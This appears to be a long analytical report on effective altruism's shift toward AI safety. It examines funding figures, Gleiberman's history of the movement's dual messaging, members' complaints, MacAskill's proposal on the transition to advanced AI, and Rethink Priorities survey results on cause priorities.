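Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay about a child drowning in a shallow pond helped inspire the movement's founders, replied on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer 2026). He also cites the 340,000 lives, and contrasts them with the deaths he blames on the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He treats AI as one cause that many effective altruists have taken up, and writes "I am not an AI doomer". But he thinks the movement was right to warn a decade ago that AI might not follow people's wishes, and he credits it with inspiring the heads of AI companies to ask for a slower pace.

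eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (9 November 2026) carried interviews by the news agency AFP. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", since global health had received much more money for many years, but he also said that AI safety was getting the most emphasis. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit, called effective altruism "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement" whose members interpret those values differently. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, had at first found the interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thought he had been "totally wrong". He said nobody would take AI safety very seriously today without the movement's pioneers.

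Brandes and Singer nearly agree with the White House memo about what happened, and differ from the adviser mainly in being glad of it. In 2025 effective altruists gave about a quarter of their money to AI, but that quarter made up more than four fifths of the total on Manifund's list of AI safety funders. Robinson's figures show that the movement doesn't work only on AI, but they don't refute the charge that it built the field.

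Olvera adds that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, with its own training programmes and many recruits who join because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism. This may be true of the people, but it is much less true of the money, most of which still comes through Coefficient Giving.

Members made a similar reply in 2022 to the complaint that effective altruism had become nothing but longtermism. One cited Open Philanthropy's grants on the EA Forum. Global health had received the most since 2012 and was still ahead in the grants made since January 2021, although AI had become a closer second. The third and fourth largest causes were criminal justice reform and farmed animals, which have little to do with the distant future. A reader objected that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder and guessed that the new FTX Future Fund, which collapsed within months, had already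 put longtermism ahead.

The member who defended the movement in 2022 wrote that it would be fine for effective altruism to become entirely longtermist if the arguments for longtermism were strong enough.

### Money, members and what leaders put first

People who say that AI is a small part of effective altruism may mean any of four things:

- Most of the movement's money goes to other causes.
- Most of its members care more about other causes.
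- Its proven results lie in other causes.
- Effective altruism is a method, and it commits nobody to a view on AI.

Each could be true while the others were false, and they need different evidence.

The claim about money has the best support. Global health received about twice as much as AI in 2025, and Robinson is right that it had been ahead for years. But the claim should specify a year, because health's lead in 2026 probably depends on one funder's decision, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell, and could change quickly.

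Even when AI gets a small share of the money, that doesn't show what the movement's leaders think is most important. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, yet in 2019 AI got only a tenth of the money. This is partly because some causes can absorb more money than others. A charity that hands out bednets can use another $50 million by covering more districts, but in 2016 Karnofsky could find few AI projects that were ready for large sums. So a funder who ranked AI first might still have spent most of the budget on malaria.

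How easily a new project gets money is a better sign of what funders want. In the 2022 discussion, one member said it was easier to find funding for their twentieth-best idea about the long-term future than for their third-best idea about animals or global poverty. That member may have had better contacts among longtermist funders. But if that experience was typical, funders were applying a lower standard to long-term work while health still received more money.

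Most members do prefer a cause other than AI, but that is almost no evidence that AI is a small part of the movement. In the movement's 2024 survey, roughly three in ten respondents chose AI as their top cause and roughly three in ten chose global health. Most members therefore prefer something other than global health too, and nobody would call global health a small part of the movement. A head count also gives a student who donates £20 a month the same weight as a grantmaker who recommends $20 million at a time.

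### The lives saved

Olvera and Singer took the figure of 340,000 lives from GiveWell. It is an estimate of the deaths that donations will prevent, and it covers only the roughly $1.4 billion given to GiveWell's current top charities, or about $4,100 per life. A newer and broader estimate, which GiveWell (2019) updated in October 2026, is that all the funds it directed from 2009 to 2025 will prevent more than 430,000 deaths.

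The health work has been growing along with the AI work. GiveWell expects the programmes it funded in 2025 to save 86,000 lives, about a fifth of the total for seventeen years. That estimate excludes any lives saved by grants with another main purpose, such as raising incomes. These figures are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that effective altruism is now an AI movement that funds bednets only for appearances.

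It is less clear who deserves the credit for this. Singer credits tens of thousands of effective altruists who give through evaluators such as GiveWell, but GiveWell counts more than 150,000 donors. Many of them presumably want to save children and have no interest in the movement. But they relied on research by an organisation at the centre of effective altruism, so the movement deserves a good part of the credit even for their gifts.

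The number of lives saved has two weaknesses as evidence about AI's place in the movement. It reflects past spending, so it would be the same even if every donor switched to AI tomorrow. There is also no similar figure for AI to compare it with, because nobody can count averted takeovers. Supporters of AI work readily admit that they have no proven results of this kind, but they reply that an unproven result may still be larger. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by about one in 19,000 would save 430,000 lives in expectation. Someone who believes that the movement's AI work has done more than that will think it has saved more people than GiveWell has, and neither Olvera's list nor Singer's essay gives that person a reason to think otherwise.

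### A method that names no cause

Olvera describes effective altruism as a set of questions: how many people something would help, whether anyone else is already working on it, whether it would happen anyway, and whether it works when tested. A person can ask all of these and conclude that AI safety is a waste of money. MacAskill's definition also allows this, because it doesn't tie the movement to any particular cause. The argument is logically correct, and it means individual members don't have to answer for opinions they don't hold.

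An outsider learns very little about the movement from this, though. Evidence-based medicine does not commit doctors to any particular drug, but most doctors who practise it will prescribe the same few drugs for high blood pressure. A neutral method may likewise lead most of its influential users to one answer. An outsider can find out whether it has only by looking at what those users fund, teach and recommend.

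The method is also less neutral between causes than its definition suggests. The movement's formula for comparing causes favours problems that are enormous and ignored, and in 2015 AI risk fitted that description better than almost anything else. Effective altruists encourage one another to take strange ideas seriously and to give distant strangers equal weight, which makes them more likely than others to worry about AI takeover. But they can follow the method and still doubt that takeover is likely or that grants would help.

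Some critics think the appeal to method is deceptive. They argue that everyone approves of doing good and nearly everyone approves of curing malaria, so what distinguishes effective altruists is their interest in AI and animals, and they should be judged on that. But acting on a belief that others merely hold is also distinctive. Everyone was presumably against lead poisoning, for example, yet philanthropists were spending very little on it.

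### Was poverty only the public face?

The most serious challenge to the reply comes from *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) by Mollie Gleiberman, who was a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. She argues that AI and other threats to humanity's survival were central to the movement from the start, while its leaders talked about poverty in public. This contradicts the common view that the movement began with poverty and drifted towards AI. She traces the movement's central concerns to transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people live far longer and outgrow their biological limits.

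Gleiberman spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without joining in or interviewing anyone. She expected interviews to be less candid than the forums. From more than 12,000 texts, she selected 4,836 for analysis, including 1,197 from three forums. She also compared old versions of websites and tracked where grants went.

Her evidence about the founders is strong. Toby Ord met Nick Bostrom at Oxford in 2003 and later wrote that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk that day. Ord was working at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped design its first logo. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the group's first American chapter in 2010, spoke to the press about poverty while writing a thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future. In 2012 MacAskill observed with approval that newcomers usually began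 with poverty or animals and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation".

She also found people who recommended keeping the two messages apart. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can said that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours should "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let committed members hear about existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it drew people towards "the actual plot". In 2015 Alexander told Matthews's readers that AI was a small part of the movement, and in the same year he wrote that supporters of AI charities should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

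By 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism was describing its recruitment as a funnel. Members of the public entered at the top, where most of the material was about giving to effective charities, and a few came out at the bottom as committed members with careers in the movement. Gleiberman argues that shared phrases made it easy for people to move down the funnel. At the top, "impartiality" meant caring about people however far away they live, and further down it meant caring about people however far in the future they live. The meaning of "doing good" changed from buying bednets to supporting the people who work on AI.

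Some members deny that anyone misled them. One, quoted by Gleiberman, came for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept longtermism, but "never felt duped". Others were uneasy. Jan Kulveit was happy with the focus on the far future when he discovered it, but in 2018 he still thought the gap between public and private messages made the movement look a little like "a conspiracy or a church". It is unclear from Gleiberman's sample or members' own impressions how common each reaction was, because people who felt cheated and left are less likely to have kept posting in the forums.

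A second answer is that the idea itself is ambiguous. "Do the most good you can" leads to bednets if one assumes that nobody can influence the far future, and to AI safety if one assumes that people can. This explains how two groups can use the same words sincerely, but not why anyone advised colleagues to mention only one of the two causes in public.

Gleiberman's own sources contain some evidence against her broader conclusion. The leader who gave the advice in 2011 estimated that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk. GiveWell began separately, among finance colleagues who were looking for good charities. Poverty work has also received more money than AI in every year that anyone has counted, which would be strange if it were merely a way of recruiting people for AI.

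The deeper disagreement is about who counts as the movement. Gleiberman holds that effective altruism is essentially what its founders, leaders and funders say it is. She sets aside people who only give to effective charities, calling them "grassroots effective altruists", halfway between insiders and outsiders. Someone who starts with the donors and the money will reach the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. Gleiberman does accept that leaders disagree among themselves, that some committed members still put poverty first, and that those who work on AI sincerely believe it is the best way to help.

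Her history gives outsiders a reason to be wary of the reply even when its facts are right. In 2011 an insider recommended talking about lives saved because it was good publicity, and in 2026 members under attack over AI are doing so again. But Singer and Robinson did not hide the AI work. Singer defended it at length, and Robinson volunteered that it gets the most emphasis. By then, guides for the movement's local groups had been warning organisers for several years that newcomers who hear only about poverty may later feel tricked.

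## Members who say AI has taken over the movement, and their remedies

Some members complain that AI now dominates the movement's conferences, career advice and conversation, and some believe it has also taken money from other causes. They know that global health still gets the most money, but they would not accept the reply that effective altruism is therefore mostly about other things.

### Fewer people to talk to

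For *GHD discussion here is slowly dying* (2026), Nick Laing, who lives in Uganda, counted the comments on posts about global health and development ("GHD") on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The average fell from more than six comments per post in December 2022, when he joined, to two by March 2026. Global health's share of posts stayed at about one in twenty throughout.

The decline began before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, so AI may not fully explain it. Laing's chart shows around nine comments per post in early 2021. Vasco Grilo, who pointed this out, also noted that time spent on the forum had kept pace with the number of posts, so the drop is probably specific to global health.

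Some of the discussion has moved off the forum. The day before he replied to Laing, Michael Plant was at a workshop on how to weigh gains in wellbeing against gains in health. An employee of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote that its global health team still produces plenty of reports but keeps many private. Others thought the evidence had become too technical for amateurs, but Laing answered that he finds some of the technical discussion of AI harder to follow. The experts may be thinking as hard as ever, but outsiders have less chance to read or challenge their work, which worries Laing because so much money depends on their conclusions. He also thinks global health brings in newcomers who later turn to animals or AI, though he doesn't expect disaster if the forum loses the subject altogether.

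A commenter had made a more personal complaint a week earlier, under a hopeful post about the movement's future by Matt Reardon, a former careers adviser at 80,000 Hours. The commenter works on something other than AI and still wants to do as much good as possible, but gets less out of belonging to the movement each year. The people they meet at conferences can rarely help. The research group Forethought used to run a fellowship that brought doctoral students from many fields to Oxford for a month, but it now studies the transition to superintelligent AI. When anyone raises this, others point to the money that still goes to GiveWell or to animals. "But this isn't an answer", the commenter wrote, because GiveWell's budget doesn't help someone whose conferences, podcasts and career advice now all focus on AI.

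The same commenter claimed that funding outside AI had "dried up". Another reader replied with a list of growing funders, including Founders Pledge, which moved $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024. The commenter admitted overstating the point but maintained that five years earlier there had been more fellowships and grants than one person could apply for.

Both of them may be right. GiveWell made 128 grants to 67 organisations in 2025, up from 55 grants to 34 organisations the year before. But Arepo, a member who was helping to start a global health project, told Laing that no funder in the movement would take an application from it. The movement's pooled fund for global health was on hold, and neither GiveWell nor Coefficient Giving accepted unsolicited proposals. Laing could suggest only a small funding circle and Scott Alexander's yearly grants.

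Even active members can badly underestimate the budget of a cause that people no longer discuss. Arepo also guessed that health got about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spends on catastrophic risk. Another reader corrected the guess, noting that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to global health and wellbeing in 2025, out of a total of a little over $1 billion.

Farewells to the movement have become familiar enough for someone to parody them. In *Giving up on EA after 13 years*, an April Fools' post, Jackson Wagner (2026) gives up on Electronic Arts, the video game company with the same initials, and donates his shares in it to charity. Several of the post's headings imitate the titles of real forum posts.

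### Whether AI took other causes' money

A cause can receive more money while its share of the total falls, if total giving grows faster. Any test of whether AI displaced other causes therefore has to start with dollar amounts. The figures below come mainly from GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2023* and *Metrics Report 2025*, which count each year from February to January. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy for most of the period.

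| Year | GiveWell raised ($ million) | From Coefficient Giving | From other donors | GiveWell directed to programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 603 | 350 | 253 | 439 |
| 2023 | 355 | 100 | 255 | 216 |
| 2024 | 415 | 108 | 307 | 397 |
| 2025 | 616 | 100 | 516 | 427 |
| 2026 | unknown | 1,000 (committed) | unknown | about 1,000 (expected) |

Global health did lose funding in 2023. GiveWell directed only half as much to charities as in 2022, mainly, it said, because Open Philanthropy's support fell by $250 million. That autumn, GiveWell said its researchers had found more cost-effective grants than it expected to be able to fund. In 2025 it still directed slightly less than in 2022, even before adjusting for inflation.

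Open Philanthropy attributed its smaller grants to GiveWell to factors other than AI. Its *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* explains that a fall in the stock market had reduced the donors' assets, so staff raised the bar, meaning the minimum good per dollar expected from a health grant. GiveWell got $350 million in 2022 instead of the planned $500 million. When Open Philanthropy announced the much lower sums for 2023 to 2025, it added that many of GiveWell's recommendations were close to the bar, so a small rise would rule out many grants. It also pointed to GiveWell's growing base of other donors. GiveWell expected those donors to give $421 million in 2024, but they gave $307 million.

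These reasons do not rule out displacement, because a funder who sets aside more for AI has less left for health and must raise the bar for health grants. But AI cannot have received most of the $250 million straight away. Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 at $46 million. That is a narrow count, but even three times as much would be little more than half of the cut, and some of it would have gone to AI anyway.

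AI's growth since then has come largely from new money. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50%, or roughly $350 million, in 2025, and about half of the increase went to AI. Its AI funding doubled while its support for GiveWell's health work stayed near $100 million, but those two budgets leave out GiveWell's other donors, who gave $209 million more than in 2024. GiveWell began 2025 with $413 million in hand and raised $189 million more than it directed that year, so lack of money was no longer limiting its grants.

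In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving promised a moderate increase for 2026, before the July surge to $1 billion. If it had kept giving $350 million a year from 2023 to 2026, GiveWell would have received $1.4 billion. With the surge, GiveWell gets about $1.3 billion, most of it up to three years late. The delay matters because a net that arrives in 2026 can't help a child who died of malaria in 2023. Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, made since the surge, was for bednets rather than AI, and gave $212 million towards a campaign in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

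Funding for animals fell 23% between 2022 and 2024 in Rubens's figures. Moore's percentages imply a strong recovery, from about $84 million in 2024 to about $200 million in 2025, but they are too heavily rounded to show its exact size. The movement's pooled fund for animals raised over $10 million in 2025 and was aiming for $20 million in 2026, according to the reader who answered the complaint about funding.

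Small causes can also lose their main funder while total funding grows. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding work on several of them, including wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds (AI systems that might have interests of their own). People who studied wild animals lost dollars, not just a share of the total. But AI safety is a poor explanation for the cuts, since one of the dropped causes, digital minds, was itself about AI.

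A stricter version of the complaint is consistent with all these figures. Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give away virtually their whole fortune, so a dollar they spend on AI can never go to nets, even if both budgets grow every year. The same argument applies equally to money spent on global health. A member named Dalva called the large increase for GiveWell a bad decision, given the needs in AI and biosecurity, but became much less opposed after hearing that the money might not come out of those budgets.

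### Going back to health, animals and giving

Members who dislike the turn to AI could try to reverse it by putting global health, farmed animals and effective giving back at the movement's centre and making AI one interest among several. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) says he has met this view more in conversation and scattered online remarks than as a worked-out plan. He suspects that some people who call for a "principles-first" movement, one that promotes a way of thinking rather than particular causes, really want to promote the causes it already had.

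One commenter on MacAskill's essay argued for returning to global poverty. Ordinary members, the commenter wrote, can't judge whether AI safety work succeeds, so they have to trust in their leaders' brilliance. But anyone can see that people in poor countries suffer in ways that a little of a rich country's spare money would prevent. Another commenter, Laing, thought MacAskill judged the movement by its new ideas and overlooked what it gets done, such as GiveWell's fundraising, campaigns against factory farming and the work on lead. Laing also warned against moving experienced people to the next cause too quickly, because organisations and careers take years to build.

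MacAskill replied that the movement's question is how to do the most good, which is harder than doing a lot of good. He expects more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, and would be very surprised if priorities chosen beforehand turned out to be right throughout. He also thinks movements tend to get stuck on old positions, citing environmentalists who oppose nuclear power.

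His reply depends on a forecast that he admits could be wrong. He sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass humans within ten years, and thinks the ideal movement would cope well with that outcome. It would not if it had let its other work decline. This is a good argument for keeping the work on health and animals strong, but a weaker one for giving AI lower priority, since AI might still surpass humans within the decade.

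Going back would also require many influential members to promote causes they think less important. The commenter who did not accept GiveWell's budget as an answer conceded that many people who work outside AI agree it is the most important issue of the time. They stay in other fields because they have spent years training for them, often on the movement's advice.

The movement could return some of its attention to global health without members changing their beliefs. Laing wants the forum's staff to feature more posts on global health, and wants people who know the subject to write and reply more. Toby Tremlett, who helps run the forum, found the numbers dismaying and announced a week of global health events for April 2026. But a conference organiser in Australasia told Laing that global health sessions are hard to plan, because talks by individual charities can be too narrow and talks on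 the basics repeat what most of the audience knows. The organiser planned to use some open questions from Laing's post, such as whether to support governments or deliver services directly.

### Letting AI safety stand on its own

Some people who work on AI safety draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that effective altruism has done its job and can fade away. MacAskill associates this view with Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. In a footnote, he gives a charitable version of it, which is that the movement helped its members notice AI about ten years before everyone else, and now that they have found the key issue of their time, they can just work on it.

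On some campuses, AI safety groups are already separating from effective altruist groups and displacing them. A commenter called cb, who had known both kinds of group at university, described the AI safety group as more serious and more alive. According to cb, its members read more outside meetings and were more willing to change careers, while the effective altruists tended to discuss ideas for their own sake.

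Reardon prefers the community, but he gives a fair account of why a separate field attracts people. A charity that needs an accountant can tell applicants that AI may be dangerous and the job pays reasonably well, without having to persuade them to care about distant strangers, give up meat or pledge a tenth of their income. A field organised this way can recruit people who would never join a moral movement, and its reputation doesn't suffer when some other part of that movement misbehaves. This mattered a great deal after FTX collapsed, when, in Reardon's view, a separate field went from being a worthwhile experiment to being the only way to escape the damage.

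The main argument against separation is that AI safety still needs people who keep asking what is most useful. One commenter complained that many researchers compare causes until they arrive at AI safety and then stop comparing. For instance, they put a lot of effort into studying the inner workings of AI models, despite serious doubts about how much this lowers the risk of extinction. MacAskill also argues that people from the movement are far more valuable to AI safety than other researchers, and he quotes a long list of well-known figures with ties to it. The list is weak evidence because, according to cb, almost everyone who thought about AI safety as late as 2022 had heard of it through effective altruism or the rationality community. Most of the field's leading names would therefore have such ties whether or not the movement's habits made them better at the work.

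Separation might suit the members who complain about AI, because general conferences would have more room for everything else if AI specialists held their own. But this would help only if somebody kept the general movement going, and people who are content to see it fade have little reason to do so. Separate groups would also still share a funder. As long as Coefficient Giving pays for most AI safety work and for much of the rest, its staff will keep weighing one against the other.

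### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill rejects both courses. He wrote his essay, published on 10 October 2025, as a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders, and in it he proposes that effective altruism take on the whole transition to a world with advanced AI. Preventing a takeover would be one part of this. The movement would also work on questions that remain even if AI systems do as they are told:

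- whether AI systems can be harmed, and what rights they should have;
- what character companies should give them, and when they should refuse an order;
- how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and how to preserve democracy;
- how to keep people from losing influence gradually, without any coup;
- what AI-driven persuasion will do to public debate, and whether AI could improve people's reasoning instead;
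- who should govern space.

He argues that these problems are together at least as important as technical alignment and biosecurity, and much more neglected. Someone who wants to do technical safety research can join an established fellowship and might then earn about $1 million a year, including shares, at an AI company, but there is almost no such route for someone who wants to prevent an AI-assisted coup. He also thinks the movement has lost its intellectual direction, and that hard, unanswered questions would bring back people who have stopped taking part.

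MacAskill attached rough percentages to the plan.

| Part of the movement | Suggested share |
|---|---|
| Teaching material on causes outside health, animals, AI safety and biosecurity | 30% or more |
| Online public debate about the transition to advanced AI | about 50% |
| People working mainly on causes outside the usual ones | about 15% now, 30% or more later |
| People who might move to those causes within a few years | 50% or more |

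The gap between the last two rows is deliberate. The new fields do not yet have enough organisations to employ many people, and MacAskill compares them with work on AI takeover around 2014. For now, he wants a few people to build these organisations while most pursue other careers and keep the option of switching. Money may not be the obstacle, since Eli Rose, whose team at Open Philanthropy paid for this kind of groundwork, commented that it was open to funding more of the areas than it received applications for.

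He would start with students. A typical member of a university group is 20 and needs about three years to become useful in AI safety, so someone recruited in 2025 would start contributing in 2028. If AI arrives quickly, that could be too late to help prevent a takeover. If it arrives slowly, a takeover is less likely and the other questions matter more. He admits that the best counterargument is that a group with a broader name might miss the current boom in AI safety.

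MacAskill doesn't want the movement to drop health, farmed animals or AI safety, and he regards his own focus as a plan for the next five years. Still, the third way would do little to satisfy someone with Laing's complaint. The movement's usual list has five causes, while MacAskill's illustrative list has sixteen, and most of the additions concern AI. Global health would stay on the list but compete with more causes for attention. MacAskill answers that AI will change every cause, and that someone who cares about poverty should already be asking how the poor can share in the gains.

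### Objections from his readers

MacAskill expected his proposal not to impress people who think an AI takeover is very likely, since they would think little else matters. Toby Ord replied that even they should divide their efforts. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it does not, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value. The chance of a very good future is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. MacAskill answered with a case less favourable to his own proposal, in which the other problems would destroy only half of the future's value.

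| Case | Value expected now | If takeover risk disappears | If both dangers halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: 90% takeover risk, 90% risk of waste | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| MacAskill: 90% takeover risk, 50% of value lost otherwise | 5% | 50% | 41% |

Ord and MacAskill add that halving two dangers is probably easier than eliminating one. But nobody is about to do either, so the value of small reductions is a better guide to the next grant or career. In Ord's example, reducing either danger by a percentage point is equally valuable. In MacAskill's, a point off the takeover risk is worth five times as much as a point off the other, because the future beyond it is worth more. Someone who accepts MacAskill's numbers should work on the other problems only if they are at least five times easier to reduce.

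RobertM, another commenter, made a more fundamental objection to MacAskill's third way. He expects people to lose control of events once superintelligent AI exists, whether the result is good or bad. Preserving democracy would then matter only if it made a friendly superintelligence more likely, and several of MacAskill's "new" causes would be either part of AI safety or irrelevant. The proposal will be much more attractive to anyone who thinks human institutions will keep some influence for decades.

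Wei Dai worried that the proposal could do harm by creating opposition to a long pause in AI development. Some of the problems, such as working out which AI systems are conscious, depend on philosophical questions that may take decades to answer, and only a long pause would give people the time. If a movement forms around solving these problems sooner, its members' jobs and reputations will depend on believing they have good solutions, and they may then resist the pause.

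MacAskill supports slowing down but thinks short delays capture much of the benefit. He thinks each doubling of the available time is worth less than the one before, so going from six months to a year would gain more than going from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. Dai answered that this overlooks how the problems combine. In his example, the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years is

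1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

which gives 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. The second decade adds half as much as the first, as MacAskill would expect. But if a good outcome requires solving four such problems, the chance of solving them all is 6%, then 32%, then 59%. Now the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Dai chose the numbers only as an illustration, and they don't show that a pause is achievable. They do show that a movement with a long list of problems, all of which it must solve, has more reason to want a long pause than a movement with only one.

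Other readers doubted whether effective altruists were the right people for the work. One of them, cb, thought that in fields this new it is easy to do nothing useful or to cause damage by setting a bad early direction, and that people in the movement overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. cb was also suspicious of choosing causes partly to revive the movement, when the aim is to do good by whatever means. A researcher who studies how humans might gradually lose influence feared that an influx of people who think mainly in terms of adding up consequences would distort the discussion. MacAskill answered that almost nobody else was working on these issues, though one reader pointed out that AI ethics scholars outside the movement had studied some of them for years.

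Jakob Lohmar wanted more research into which of the new causes deserve attention before the movement invests heavily in them. This is hard to dispute, since MacAskill himself expects some of them to come to nothing. zdgroff, who liked much of the essay, would be concerned if more than 50–60% of the movement's discussion were about AI, because variety shows newcomers that people can share its principles and still disagree. MacAskill's target of 50% for online debate is at the bottom of that range.

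### Rebuilding the general community

Reardon would rather start with people than with a list of causes. He thinks effective altruists reached a consensus on AI by concentrating on the next step, which meant working on the most important problem, hiring more people to do it, and not getting bogged down in morals. This produced competent specialists but fewer people who could question the plan. The most impressive people he knows usually began by wanting to do good, argued about the basic ideas, and worked out their own view of the world before choosing a job. In March 2026 he was looking for a co-founder for a project to revive local, in-person groups where newcomers could do the same.

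He would leave the choice of cause to them. He complains that many organisations judge a group by how many of its members take jobs at a short list of approved places. A former careers adviser himself, he thinks this measure discourages people from reasoning for themselves. He would instead judge a group by whether its members can challenge his opinions and teach him something important about the world's problems. He would still count the project a failure if very few of them went on to ambitious, useful work.

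One reader doubted that anyone could recreate a community that had depended on particular people at a particular time. Another expected trouble with the programme, because half of the likely audience sees AI as the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is overhyped. A third thought the movement existed for such disagreement, because if everyone already agreed on the best cause, they could work on it without effective altruism.

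The commenter who made the original complaint objected that someone who can attend two conferences a year will learn more about global health at a global health conference, where many people outside the movement are also trying to do the most good. Reardon largely agreed. He doubts that the general community ever gave specialists much professional help throughout their careers, and thinks its value lies in helping young people choose a field and keeping everyone else motivated and informed. They agreed on the idea of a moral or social community, and one of the first events Reardon had thought of was a shared reading followed by a sermon or debate.

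Reardon's plan addresses the loss of attention more directly than the others, and it does not need funders to move money between causes. But he concedes that the organisations that now support new members have mostly lost interest in people who doubt that AI will transform the world, and that projects outside AI will face a higher bar at Coefficient Giving. He hopes the founders of those projects will find money and partners outside the movement. He also thinks many educated people reject the prospect of transformative AI for bad reasons, and he wants the groups to help them correct these errors. The plan could therefore succeed by his own standard if it persuaded most newcomers to work on AI, even though global health specialists would still have few colleagues to talk to.

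## What surveys, jobs and events show about AI's place in the movement

Effective altruists rate AI risk about as highly as global health, but those who work for the movement are more than twice as likely to work on AI. Both findings come from the Effective Altruism Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two.

### How members rate each cause

Rethink Priorities opened the latest full survey late in 2024 to anyone who identified with effective altruism or took part in it, however loosely. In its proposal, *2024 version of the EA survey*, it planned to reach them through the EA Forum, social media, local groups and partner organisations. Of the 2,078 people who took part, about 1,850 rated the causes.

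The question asked how much effective altruists should prioritise each cause. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, set out the five-point scale: 1 means that a cause should get no resources, 2 some resources and 3 significant resources, while 4 makes it a near-top priority and 5 the top priority. The 2024 results below draw partly on a summary by Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

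| Cause | Average rating | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | just under 4 | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | just under 4 | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | slightly lower | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | slightly lower again | 21% | about 55% |
| Climate change | about 3 | no figure | 35% |
| Mental health | between 2 and 3 | 5% | 19% |

People rated each cause separately, so they could name more than one top priority. Some must have, because the top-priority figures add up to 106% even with climate change left out. The 35% for AI is therefore not the share of members who put it ahead of everything else.

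In 2015 global health had by far the highest rating of any cause. Ratings for most causes rose until 2020, but since 2022 only AI and animal welfare have gained. AI's rating has climbed steadily since the survey first included it, and in 2024 it matched global health's.

The respondents behind this trend were largely different people from year to year. Roughly three quarters of those who answered in 2022 do not appear in the 2024 data, either because they skipped the survey or because Rethink Priorities could not match their email addresses. The number who rated the causes also fell by about 40%. The highly engaged share of respondents rose from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, which alone would have raised AI's average rating, because highly engaged members favour AI. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because AI's rating also rose among less engaged members over those years.

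AI's rating also rose between 2022 and 2024, while agreement with longtermism fell very slightly. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. The pattern fits Zabel's argument that people can take up AI risk without being longtermists, although members who accept longtermism still rate AI higher than those who don't.

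### When members have to divide the money

In a smaller survey between December 2023 and January 2024, Rethink Priorities asked about 600 people what percentage of the movement's resources each cause should get. This made them choose between causes, whereas ratings let people call every cause important. On average, respondents gave 29.7% to global health, 23.2% to AI, 18.7% to farmed animals, 16.0% to other existential risks, 5.1% to wild animals and 7.3% to everything else.

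Global health gets the largest share here, but its lead depends on how the other causes are grouped. AI and the other existential risks together get 39%, while farmed and wild animals together get 23.8%, about the same as AI alone. Elsey and Moss estimated that about half of members would give global health their largest share, or tie it for largest, and that 37% would do the same for AI.

The 2024 survey used broader categories. Respondents gave 36.6% to causes that help people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to animals and 10.0% to other causes. These averages add up to more than 100% because not everyone filled in every category. AI belonged under the longtermist heading, though someone who expected an AI takeover within ten years might not have seen it as a long-term cause. Most respondents seem to have put it there, since those who rated AI highly gave longtermist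 causes almost twice as much as those who did not.

### Highly engaged members

The more involved people are in the movement, the more they favour AI. In 2024, highly engaged respondents allocated 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents allocated 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Engagement predicted these answers far better than age, gender or ethnicity.

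In the 2022 survey, 47% of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, such as AI or biosecurity, and 13% gave it only to global poverty or other near-term causes. Less engaged members leaned slightly the other way, with 31% giving their highest rating only to near-term causes and 26% only to longtermist ones.

A commenter, Grayden, objected that the measure is unfair to people who care about global health, because they often give money or work outside the movement and so count as less engaged even if they are equally committed. The 2024 answers partly support this. Working full time on an important cause was the main way of doing good for 42% of highly engaged respondents and 12% of less engaged ones, while 17% and 38% said it was giving. But David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that other measures of involvement show the same pattern. Even people who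 have taken the Giving What We Can pledge favour longtermist causes more than other respondents do.

It is harder to say why more involved people tend to support AI work more. People may hear good arguments and change their minds, or those who doubt the arguments may leave. Money may also play a part. Another commenter, Devon, pointed out that Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of the funding for building the movement and that most of this went to longtermist work, so global health had kept its high rating despite a large funding disadvantage. Moss agreed that funding matters, but doubted that anyone could simply adjust the results for it. He suspected that well-respected members win people over in ways that depend little on grants, and that extra money for persuasion soon stops having much effect.

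### What leaders want

Leaders of the movement's organisations lean further towards AI, mainly at the expense of global health. In 2024, 39 leaders of community-building groups and projects met in California, according to *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary*. Twenty-five of them answered Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, which asked, among other things, how the movement should divide its money over the next five years.

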